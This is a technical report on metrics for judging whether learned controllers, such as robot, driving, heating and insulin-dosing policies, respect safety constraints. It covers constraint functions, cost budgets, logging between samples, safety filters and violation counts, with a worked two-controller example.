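# Metrics for Judging Whether a Learned Controller Respects Safety Constraints

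## Controllers, constraints and trajectories

A controller is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes next. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a neural network that turns a walking robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Machine learning researchers usually call a controller a policy. A learned controller is one that its designers obtained from data or from trial and error instead of writing the rule themselves. Many learned controllers work near people or on expensive hardware, so their tasks come with safety constraints, which are states the system must avoid and limits on energy or risk. Safety metrics use recorded runs to measure how often a controller breaks a constraint, how close it comes to breaking one, and how much of the allowed energy or risk it uses.

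A run, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete sequence of states and actions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their networks issued target joint positions 50 times a second in simulated runs of 10 seconds, so a full run contained 500 decisions, any one of which could tip the robot over.

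### Why training does not guarantee safety

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An algorithm lets the controller act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to make higher rewards more likely. This process does not rule out an unsafe action that receives a high reward. Mestres and colleagues had the humanoid imitate squatting and crawling motions under limits on its height. Controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, broke the limits, while those trained with a constrained method on the same task reward respected them.

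Subtracting a penalty from the reward can discourage unsafe behaviour, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no one can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the controller learns unsafe behaviour; if it is too severe, the controller may learn nothing. The humanoid experiments support this. PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as the constrained method on the squatting task, but the right weight depended heavily on the task. In a separate drone experiment, larger penalties made training unstable.

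Writing the limit into the training problem helps, but the trained controller may still exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms that train against a limit on unsafe behaviour. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, three of the five ended with averages between 47 and 52. Several of these algorithms use a multiplier that raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the estimated average is too high. With neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that the controller will end up within the limit. Some methods have proven guarantees, but these hold only under certain conditions. Mestres and colleagues bound the violation during training, but say that their experiments used fewer sample runs than the bound requires.

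Conditions can also change after training. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a driving controller whose safety margin is adequate in sparse traffic but too small in dense traffic. Tomashevskiy added a safety filter, a separate layer that replaces proposed actions that look unsafe. Across four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The remaining collisions are a reason to measure the filtered system too.

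### The constraint function

To measure safety, an evaluator first needs a number that separates allowed states from forbidden ones. The constraint function h supplies it. For a state s,

- h(s) > 0 means that the state is allowed, with room to spare;
- h(s) = 0 means that the state is on the boundary, which is still allowed;
- h(s) < 0 means that the state is forbidden.

For a robot that must keep 0.30 m away from obstacles, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.30 m. At a distance of 0.50 m, h is 0.20 m. At 0.10 m, h is −0.20 m, so the robot has broken the constraint even though it has not touched anything.

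The notation comes from control theory. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) define the safe set as all states with h at or above zero, and call a system safe if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. They add that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the set even when it should mathematically stay inside. An older family of barrier functions grows to infinity at the boundary, but h stays finite there and is still meaningful outside the set. This suits an evaluator, who needs to know how far past the boundary a state went.

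Papers differ in the sign of the constraint function and in what it describes, and both differences cause trouble in practice. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write constraints as c ≤ 0, so positive values are violations. Setting h = −c converts these constraints to the form h ≥ 0. In *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026), the set where h ≥ 0 only has to lie inside the set of states that meet the safety specification. A designer may choose a smaller set because the controller can reliably remain in it. A negative h is then a warning, but the state may still meet the specification. In this report, h always stands for the requirement itself.

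A task with several requirements has several constraint functions. For a walking humanoid, Mestres and colleagues required the base to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground, its roll and pitch to stay within fixed angles, and the robot's centre of pressure to stay within the area its feet support. The height requirement gives h = base height − 0.67 m. A state is allowed only if every function is at or above zero.

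### Limits at every moment and limits on totals

The value of h must stay at or above zero at every moment of a run. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the terms state-wise and instantaneous for constraints of this type. An energy allowance limits only the total over the run, so a robot can use a lot of energy in one second and save it in the next. But a robot that spends one second too close has violated the distance constraint, even if it keeps a safe distance for the other nine seconds.

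Each type can be written as the other. Suppose an evaluator assigns a cost of 1 to every step with h below zero and 0 to every other step, so that the total cost of a run is its number of violating steps. Requiring a total of zero in every run is then the same as requiring h ≥ 0 at every recorded step. Allowing a total of 25 is much weaker, because the robot may spend 25 steps in forbidden states, possibly all in a row.

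For the opposite conversion, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, track the remaining budget. In the simplest case, the tracker starts at the full budget and falls by the cost of each step. Since costs are never negative, the run stays within budget exactly when the tracker never drops below zero. The remaining budget can therefore serve as a constraint function, and it also shows when the budget ran out.

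### The constrained Markov decision process

Most research on safe reinforcement learning states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, says the book deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput.

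1. The system starts in a state drawn at random from a set of possible starts.
2. At step t the controller observes the state s_t and picks an action a_t.
3. The system moves to a new state, partly by chance. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
4. The step earns a reward r_t for progress on the task and incurs a cost c_t, zero or more, for unsafe behaviour.
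5. The run ends when the task ends or time runs out. Its total reward R is the sum of the r_t, and its total cost C is the sum of the c_t.

Among all controllers, the problem is to find the one that does the following, where E stands for the expected value, the average over infinitely many runs:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, which a person chooses. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming studied, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and d is 25. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

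"Cost" means different things in control theory and in CMDPs. Brunke and colleagues follow control theory and use "cost function" for the task objective, which the controller should minimize. In a CMDP, the task objective is the reward, and "cost" refers only to safety.

Many algorithms train on discounted sums of cost, which give later steps less weight and can make a controller appear to meet a budget it exceeds. For example, a controller that incurs an average cost of 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 50, twice a budget of 25, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step the sum is only about 5. Tetteh and Fleming compare the undiscounted total with the budget, and an evaluator should do the same unless the requirement itself is discounted.

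### Three readings of a budget

"Total cost of at most d" leaves open whether a single run may go over. There are three common readings:

- **On average:** E[C] ≤ d. This is the CMDP's own constraint.
- **With high probability:** P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, where P stands for probability and δ is the share of runs that may go over, for instance 0.05.
- **In every run:** P(C ≤ d) = 1.

A controller that meets the budget in every run also meets it on the average and high-probability readings, but neither of those two implies the other. The table shows four batches of 100 runs with d = 25 and δ = 0.05. Each batch stands for the controller's complete behaviour. The first batch is an example from Tetteh and Fleming; the others are made up for comparison.

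| Costs of the 100 runs | Mean cost | Runs within budget | On average | With probability 0.95 | In every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 runs at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 90 | met | broken | broken |
| 4 runs at 0, 96 at 26 | 24.96 | 4 | met | broken | broken |
| 97 runs at 0, 3 at 1,000 | 30 | 97 | broken | met | broken |
| 100 runs at 25 | 25 | 100 | met | met | met |

Trained controllers can also meet a cost limit on average but exceed it in many runs. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a controller to keep its average cost within 25 on a simulated driving task. Its mean cost was 24.4, but 36.4% of its runs exceeded the limit, and those runs had an average cost of 46.0. A version that penalised only the cost above the limit exceeded it in 9.4% of runs. Wachi and colleagues warn that stricter constraints usually lower the reward, but in this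 case it fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

The phrase "with high probability" means different things in different papers. Brunke and colleagues define a probabilistic constraint that applies to each time step separately. If a controller is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, about 9.5% of its runs contain a violation. Mestres and colleagues require the state to stay in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability applies to the learning process. The theorem states that, with high probability, every controller chosen for use during learning has an expected cost within budget. The paper notes that this guarantee does not cover single runs.

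The probability that a run contains at least one violating step is never larger than the expected number of violating steps per run. A controller that averages at most 0.05 violating steps per run therefore has no violations in at least 95% of its runs. The reverse does not hold, because a controller with 20 violating steps in one run out of 20 also has no violations in 95% of its runs, yet it averages one violating step per run. Mestres and colleagues relied on this link between averages and probabilities when they trained their robots. A constraint based only on whether a run was safe tended to stall learning, so they trained on a sum of step costs instead. The constraint used in training can therefore differ from the one users need, and the evaluation should test the one users need.

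How to read a constraint depends on what a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints, which allow no violations, where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. It accepts soft constraints where the system can recover, such as after going slightly too fast. An average budget suits harm that accumulates, such as wear on a joint, but is a poor way to state a limit on collisions with people.

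### The worked example

A small, invented data set illustrates the metrics throughout. A robot moving among obstacles must keep h, its distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.30 m, at or above zero at every moment, and it may use at most 100 J of energy per run. Two controllers, A and B, each make five 10-second runs of 100 steps. A violating step is a step at which h is negative.

| Controller | Run | Violating steps | Minimum h (m) | Energy (J) |
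|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 60 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 55 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 65 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.35 | 60 |
| A | 5 | 20 | −0.20 | 140 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −0.02 | 95 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −0.01 | 98 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −0.02 | 96 |
| B | 4 | 4 | −0.03 | 99 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −0.02 | 97 |

The 20 violating steps in A's fifth run are consecutive. In each of B's runs, the four violating steps form two separate pairs of consecutive steps. The ranking of the two controllers will depend on the metric.

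## Setting up the test and the log

The figures for controllers A and B would have been different if the robot had started elsewhere, if the log had been finer, or if each run had stopped at its first violation. An evaluator should make and record these choices before looking at any results.

### Start states, layouts and disturbances

Each run of a test is a draw from a range of situations. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, provide simulated tasks with drones and a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) in which an evaluator can vary:

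- the start state;
- physical properties such as mass and length;
- the actions on their way to the motors;
- the observations on their way to the controller;
- outside forces such as wind.

The disturbances are repeatable, so you can test two controllers under the same ones. In tasks with obstacles, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also varies their number, whether they move, and whether the robot can drive through them.

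Easy start states make safety metrics less informative. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer for controllers that work from camera images. In 388 of the 997 tasks in one test set, the object the robot had to move was already at its goal. Without the safety layer, the controller finished safely in 97.49% of all 997 tasks, but in only 95.89% of the other 609. It finished safely in 90.62% of a separate set of 32 tasks near a hazard.

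An evaluator can add harder start states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its safety filter on a mixture of ordinary start states and states collected from other runs, and draws training starts from near states where the filter fails but could still recover. Results from hard starts belong in a separate row because they do not estimate the violation rate in ordinary use. The evaluator should leave out starts from which no action could prevent a violation, because they do not test the controller.

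The strength of the disturbances matters as much as their type. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark, suggests ranges such as gravity from its normal value to about twice that, and warns that the choice of range can significantly affect how algorithms score. A report of violation rates should therefore give the ranges used. It should also give the number of runs, which depends on how rare a violation the evaluator wants to rule out.

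### Matching the training conditions or shifting away from them

A test under training conditions shows whether the controller learned to respect the constraint at all, but it gives little evidence about other conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference using controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients, whose blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They trained the controllers with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on one patient per age group and tested them on patients not used in training.

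For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time outside the safe range rose by 8 to 13 percentage points. The algorithm that did best on the training patients went from 10.6% to 22.3%. The eighth algorithm had almost no gap, but only because it did badly in both tests, with patients out of range 63% of the time in the first and 61% in the second. A report should therefore give both levels as well as the gap. Evaluation runs also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which gives errors more time to build up. An evaluator who changes both the patient and the length of the run should also test each change alone.

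The claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" is too vague to check. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change: the start states, what the controller observes, how the system carries out its actions, how the world responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and in the paper's own experiments, methods ranked differently depending on which of these changed. Results for the camera-based controllers also depended on what changed. Deng and colleagues altered the colours or the resolution of the images on three tasks, and the safety layer improved the rate of safe arrival in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, blurred images of a doorway set off false alarms, and the controller arrived safely in 56.5% of runs with the safety layer, compared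 with 62.0% without it.

The size of the shift matters too. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets a limit of 0.05 on violations by a robot controller that can decline to act. The median violation was 0.027 under ordinary conditions and 0.038 to 0.044 under three mild shifts. It rose to 0.087 when a test parameter left the range used for calibration, and to 0.112 further outside that range. *SEVI* (2026) measures the shift itself as a run's distance from the average of ordinary runs, scaled by their spread, in the internal features of the network that predicts danger. Ordinary runs averaged about 1.2, while runs with distracting objects and different cables exceeded 8.5. Reporting this distance lets readers check that a "shifted" test differed from training.

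### What to record

The log should hold the value of h at every step, because a bare yes-or-no flag cannot show how deep a violation went or what a different tolerance would have done. A useful log contains:

- the start state, the layout, the disturbances and the random seed;
- the time, every constraint function, the cost and the energy used at each step;
- the action the controller proposed and the action the system executed;
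- the time at which the run ended, and why.

In a simulator, the evaluator should compute h from the true state, not from the controller's observations. The simulated glucose sensor that Kwon and colleagues use can drift by up to 10% in either direction, in addition to its other errors. If true glucose is 66 mg/dL and the sensor reads 10% too high, the log will show 72.6 and no violation. The sensor also never reads below 40 mg/dL, so its readings don't show how low glucose falls in the worst episodes.

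The true state is rarely available on a real machine. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) had only a GPS antenna, a steering sensor and a motion sensor on a 23-tonne loader. The antenna never came closer than 2.04 m to the walls. Subtracting half the machine's 3.01 m width gives a clearance of about 0.5 m. This calculation assumes that the loader is parallel to the wall, and it covers only the front body, although the rear body of a jointed machine follows a different path. Such assumptions need to be stated beside the inferred clearance.

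### Violations between samples

A log shows h only at certain instants. Suppose that h changes by at most L per second and that samples are Δt seconds apart. Every moment of the run is then within Δt/2 of a sample, so h at that moment differs from the sampled value by at most LΔt/2. It follows that

true minimum ≥ sampled minimum − LΔt/2.

For a robot that moves at up to 1 m/s among fixed obstacles, L is 1 m/s. At 10 samples a second, the possible error is 0.05 m. If the sampled minimum is 0.03 m, the true minimum could be −0.02 m, so the run may not have been clean. If the obstacles move, their speed adds to L, so a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s raises the possible error to 0.125 m.

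Neighbouring samples can reduce the uncertainty about h between readings. Between two consecutive samples h₁ and h₂, h cannot fall below (h₁ + h₂ − LΔt)/2. If the samples on both sides of the 0.03 m reading are 0.09 m, h stayed at or above 0.01 m in those two intervals.

The log for controllers A and B also has 10 samples a second. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, A's first four runs have no violations between samples either, because their sampled minima are all at least 0.25 m. At that speed, B's true minima could be as low as −0.06 to −0.08 m.

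Controllers with a mathematical safety proof can also violate constraints between checks. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that these filters check an action at one instant and then apply it until the next check, typically with no guarantee in between. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) adds that long intervals and fast-moving systems make such brief violations worse. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a method for avoiding hidden moving obstacles, has a continuous-time guarantee, but its implementation enforces the constraints only at sampled times, so violations can still occur between them.

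Coarse sampling can make a system look safer than it is. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) computed the states from which a controller can keep one example system safe. Some states counted as safe with a 1.5-second step but not with a 0.5-second step, because the coarser calculation missed violations between its steps.

Logging faster than the controller acts reduces this error. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves that, when the rate of change is bounded, the possible overshoot shrinks in proportion to Δt. Fast logging is easy in a simulator. safe-control-gym updates its physics 1,000 times a second, so logging every update cuts the error for the 1 m/s robot to 0.5 mm. On the loader, the safety filter acts 4 times a second and the inner control loop 100 times. At 2 m/s, logging at the filter's rate would leave an uncertainty of 0.25 m, half the estimated clearance, while logging at the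 inner loop's rate would leave 0.01 m.

### Tolerance, and an audit of the motion between steps

Computers round numbers, so a robot exactly on the boundary may produce an h of −0.0000001 m. To avoid counting this as a violation, an evaluator can count only steps where h is below −ε, where ε is a tolerance far smaller than any depth that matters. In the worked example, a tolerance of one micrometre changes nothing, but a tolerance of 0.05 m would erase all 20 of B's violating steps, since B never went deeper than 0.03 m. A would then be the only controller with a violation.

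Some requirements do forgive a shallow touch, and the rules should then say how much. Deng and colleagues wrote such rules for an independent evaluator that treats every controller alike. In their two-room navigation task, a disc-shaped agent has to pass through a doorway, and the evaluator measures in pixels how far the agent cuts into the wall. A run fails if it breaks any of three rules:

| Quantity | A run fails if | Example of a failure |
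|---|---|---|
| Depth in a single step | it exceeds 0.501 pixels | one cut of 0.6 pixels |
| Cumulative added depth | it exceeds 1.001 pixels | four separate cuts of 0.3 pixels |
| Persistence | cuts occur in 3 consecutive steps | three cuts of 0.1 pixels in a row |

The two depth limits each include a numerical tolerance of 0.001, and the rest is deliberate leniency, so a single cut of 0.4 pixels passes. In the other four tasks, any depth beyond the numerical tolerance is a failure.

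The evaluator also checks between the logged positions. In the two navigation tasks, it checks the whole path that the agent's disc would sweep under the commanded motion. In the robot arm and object-moving tasks, it checks the geometry after every internal physics step.

Checking the commanded path matters because the simulator does not let the agent enter a wall. It cancels the part of the motion that points into the wall, and the agent slides along the surface, often towards the goal. Logged positions alone would not show most of these attempts to enter a wall. In one comparison, the controller without the safety layer reached the goal in 203 of 300 runs, but 89 of those runs failed the audit. When Deng and colleagues changed the simulator so that the agent stopped at first contact, this controller's arrival rate fell from 67.7% to 39.0%. With the safety layer, the rate was 54.0% in both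 versions of the simulator.

### Whether a run stops at its first violation

Many simulators end a run when something goes wrong, as one version of the cart-pole task in safe-control-gym does when the pole tilts past its limit. A run that stops at its first violation can contain only one violating step. Controllers A and B each have 20 violating steps in the full log, but with early stopping A would have 1 and B would have 5, so A would look safer by this count. The share of runs with a violation would stay the same, at one in five for A and five in five for B. The log would no longer show the depth of A's violation, because it would end at the first negative value of h, before h reached −0.20 m.

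Early stopping also shortens the exposure, the total time under test. If B's first violation came one second into each run, its five runs would give 5 seconds of driving instead of 50, and the hazards later in the course would go untested. Roullier and colleagues had this problem when they compared three filters in simulation. One filter got stuck at the first obstacle after 27 seconds. Its average tracking error was 1.65 m, compared with 3.60 m for a filter that completed the course in 177 seconds, but the lower average covered only those 27 seconds and left out most of the course.

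In simulation, it is usually better to let a run continue for as long as the simulated behaviour is still meaningful. Kwon and colleagues stop only when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, so they keep counting ordinary violations. On hardware, an operator may have to stop a run at once to prevent damage. The report should then include the time under test next to the violation counts, along with how the missing steps were treated. Leaving them out of an average favours a controller whose worst runs end early.

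### Testing with the safety filter on and off

An evaluator should test a controller that has a safety filter both with the filter on and with it off, using the same start states and disturbances. The filtered runs measure the system that people will use, while the unfiltered runs show how much of the safety comes from the controller, which matters if the filter fails or meets conditions its designers did not expect. If a violation could hurt someone or break the machine, the evaluator should do the unfiltered runs in simulation.

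Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, applied this idea to heating controllers for simulated buildings. Two protective layers could change each action: a filter based on the temperature limits, and a guard that kept the heating equipment within settings from past safe operation. At every step, Wang predicted how far the temperature would leave the comfort range under the proposed action and under the executed one. For a simple rule-based controller, the average fell from 0.736 to 0.302 after the corrections, which masked the controller's poor proposals. For all six learned controllers, the average rose, in one case from 0.028 to 0.159. The guard is a likely cause because it restricts equipment settings, not temperatures. Someone who saw only the executed actions in the log would have attributed the increase to the controllers.

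Runs with protection off are still needed when the proposed actions are logged, because an active filter keeps the system in mild states, where even a weak controller may propose few unsafe actions. Wang trained one controller to rely less on its protective layers, which lowered its violation before correction by 0.0055 with the guard on and by 0.333 with the guard off. Without the guard, another controller drove its simulated equipment into physically impossible operation, using 2.6 million kWh instead of 586 kWh.

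"Off" also needs a definition. Kwon and colleagues tested their controllers with and without a filter that predicts glucose, and the filter raised the time in the safe range by up to 14 percentage points. But in both cases, fixed rules in the simulator blocked insulin at low glucose readings and most meals at high ones. The comparison therefore measures what the filter adds to those rules and does not show how a controller would perform with no protection.

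The size of a filter's interventions is also a metric. All three of the loader's filters kept the machine clear of obstacles in simulation, but the one that got stuck changed the speed command by 1.304 m/s on average, compared with 0.010 and 0.022 m/s for the two that finished. A filter can therefore have a clean safety record and still stop the machine from doing its job. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports intervention effort over 100 test cases, and its filter needed about half as much effort as a conventional one.

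Constant small corrections and a rare, large one may give the same average, so the log should also yield the share of steps with an intervention, the largest single correction, and how often the filter switches on and off. Rapid switching near the boundary can wear out a machine's actuators even when h never becomes negative.

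## Counting violations

Once the log records h at every step, the simplest safety metric is the number of violations divided by the amount of testing. Controllers A and B have the same number of violating steps, but whether they look equally safe depends on what the evaluator counts and divides by.

### Five rates and their denominators

The last two rows of the table count violation events. An event is an unbroken series of violating steps, so A has one event and B has ten. The rates per kilometre assume that each controller drove 40 m over its five runs.

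| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step violation rate | violating steps ÷ all steps | 20/500 = 4% | 20/500 = 4% |
| Episode violation rate | runs with at least one violating step ÷ all runs | 1/5 = 20% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Share of time in violation | seconds with h below zero ÷ all seconds | 2/50 = 4% | 2/50 = 4% |
| Events per hour | events ÷ hours under test | 72 | 720 |
| Events per kilometre | events ÷ kilometres driven | 25 | 250 |

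The step rate and the share of time agree here because every step lasts 0.1 seconds. If step lengths vary, the share of time is the better measure, because the step rate weights a 0.01-second step the same as a 1-second step.

When runs differ in length, the violation rate also depends on how they are combined. Suppose one run has 100 clean steps and another ends after 10 steps, 5 of them violating. Pooling all the steps gives a rate of 5/110, or 4.5%, but averaging the two runs' rates gives 25%. The pooled rate estimates how much of the operating time is unsafe, while the average weights every run equally, regardless of length.

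Papers also use similar names for different quantities. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines "violation rate" as the share of evaluation runs (100 by default) with at least one violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines it as the share of training runs whose total cost exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5 violating steps per run, this second definition would give 20% for A and 0% for B, reversing their order on the episode violation rate. *CSPO* (2026) defines "violation frequency" as the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit.

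A success rate differs from an episode violation rate because a trial can fail without breaking a constraint. *Learning Dynamics under Environmental Constraints via Measurement-Induced Bundle Structures* (Zheng and Mei, 2025) compared 15 methods on three simulated robots and reported the share of steps that satisfied the constraint and the share of trials that reached the goal without a violation. One predictive controller had the best result on the first measure, 99.7%, and the worst on the second, 67.7%. The success rate does not show how many of the failed trials broke the constraint and how many only failed to reach the goal.

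### Hours, kilometres and early stopping

An episode violation rate depends on how long the episodes are. If a controller has a 20% chance of a violation in each 10-second period, and the periods are independent, it has a 74% chance of at least one violation in a minute. Rates per hour or per kilometre avoid this problem for systems that operate continuously, such as cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes crashes per million miles because its fleet is growing, so the number of crashes could rise even while the rate falls. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, it reports 0.71 crashes with an injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. But crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. The human benchmark is 7.25 in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a driver could appear safer just by driving more in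 Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

A penalty for violations with no distance in the denominator can reward a controller for stopping. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, used to multiply a controller's score by a factor below 1 for every infraction, such as a collision or a run red light. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) works out the consequence. If the infractions in each kilometre multiply the score by I on average, a controller that completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres has an expected score of about

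100 · x · I^(Lx).

The first part grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty shrinks the score exponentially. For the tested controller, I was about 0.43 and L about 10.3 km, so the score peaks if it stops at 1.18 km. Without early stopping, the controller completed 68.53% of the route on average and scored 0.96. Stopping after about 1.5 km reduced completion to 11.47% but raised the score to 5.10, although the controller drove no better.

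The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, divide the score by 1 plus a weighted sum of infractions. If infractions occur at a constant rate per kilometre, the resulting score keeps rising with distance, so a controller can no longer raise its score by stopping early. The leaderboard also reports the number of infractions of each type per kilometre, which an evaluator can understand without knowing the scoring formula.

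### From a small step rate to a large episode rate

A step violation rate can look reassuringly small. If each step has a probability p of being a violation, and the steps are independent, the probability that a run of T steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If violations are independent across steps, a step violation rate of 0.1% gives an episode violation rate of about 63% over 1,000 steps. Keeping the episode rate at 1% would require a step rate of about 0.001%, or one violating step in 100,000.

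The formula is a useful warning but a poor estimate, because steps in a real run are not independent. Suppose a robot violates its constraint by being too close to an obstacle 0.1% of the time, and each run lasts 10 seconds. At 100 samples a second, a run has 1,000 steps, and the formula predicts violations in 63% of runs. At 1,000 samples a second, it predicts them in more than 99.99% of runs. Changing the logging rate cannot make such a large difference to how often the robot gets too close, so the independence assumption must be wrong.

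Without that assumption, the step rate gives little information about the episode rate. If the step rate is p and every run has T steps, the episode rate can be as low as p, when the violating runs are in violation at every step, or as high as p × T (up to 100%), when each violating run has a single violating step. For a step rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps per run, the episode rate can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. An evaluator who has the log should therefore count the violating runs directly.

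### Why violations cluster

Violating steps usually come in streaks because physical states change gradually. A robot that is 0.20 m too close to an obstacle will still be too close a tenth of a second later. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) links such clusters to the memory of the underlying process.

Zheng and Mei's results suggest that violations can be heavily concentrated in a few trials. Their method violated the constraint at 0.7% of steps, and its trials took 383 steps on average. If violations occurred independently at each step, about 93% of trials would contain at least one. But 96.3% of trials reached the goal without a violation, so at most 3.7% contained any. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over three different robots, but rounding can't explain such a large gap.

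Statisticians who study rare extremes, such as floods and heatwaves, have a correction for clustering. Auld and Papastathopoulos (2019), in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences*, describe the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. For rare events in a long sequence, 1/θ is the average number of extreme values in a cluster. Applied to violations, the correction changes the formula to

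1 − (1 − p)^(θT).

With p = 0.1%, 1,000 steps and an average streak of 20 steps, θ is 0.05 and the predicted episode rate falls from 63% to about 5%. For controller A, whose only streak lasts 20 steps, the corrected formula gives 18.5%, close to the observed 20%, while the uncorrected formula gives 98%. For B, whose streaks last 2 steps, the corrected formula gives 87%, but the observed rate is 100%. B has exactly two streaks in every run, so its violations are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

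*The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) applies the same correction to engineering loads, where assuming independence overstates the largest load. The standard version assumes that a process's statistics stay the same over time, which is not true of many robot tasks. In a simulated task where a cart swings up a pole, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) found that violations became more frequent as the cart swung back and forth. Auld and Papastathopoulos extend the theory to some changing processes by averaging a local index over time, but they still assume that an extreme value is equally likely at every step, which is not true of a course with one narrow doorway.

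Counting events also requires a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. The usual rule ends an event after a fixed number of clean steps in a row, and Auld and Papastathopoulos note that results are sensitive to that number. If three clean steps separate the two pairs in each of B's runs, requiring one clean step gives ten events, but requiring five clean steps gives five events. The evaluator should fix the number before the test, preferably as a length of time. For example, half a second might be long enough for the robot to have recovered.

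### What a count leaves out

A count of violations leaves out depth, duration and near misses. A went 0.20 m past the boundary and B at most 0.03 m, but each violating step adds one to the total. Runs that cleared the boundary by 1 mm and by 0.35 m both count as clean. Severity can vary widely within one count. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

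Averages also don't show how violations are distributed over runs. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compared an agent trained to limit violations in each run with one trained to limit the average across runs. On one task, with the two agents matched as closely as possible on average reward, the first had more than one violation in 10% of its runs and the second in 55%. In the worst tenth of their runs, the first averaged 1.14 violations and the second 3.73. A list or histogram of violating steps per run shows such differences and takes almost no extra work.

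### The longest streak

Duration has a metric of its own. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which measures the longest unbroken violations. They designed it for controllers that are still learning, but it also works on test runs of a finished controller. The calculation has five steps:

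1. Choose which part of training to evaluate, such as the first third.
2. In each run from that part, find the longest streak of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the run.
3. Group the runs into the batches that the algorithm collected between updates, and keep the largest value in each batch.
4. Keep only the worst batches, for instance the highest 10% of these values.
5. Average the values that remain.

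If the five runs of each controller form one batch, A's value is 20/100 = 0.20 and B's is 2/100 = 0.02. The metric separates two controllers with the same step violation rate and ranks them in the opposite order from the episode violation rate.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on seven simulated tasks, with three training seeds each. In four of the tasks, the agent earns reward for approaching the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden region around it. On the hardest of these, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, equivalent to streaks of 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a 50-step run.

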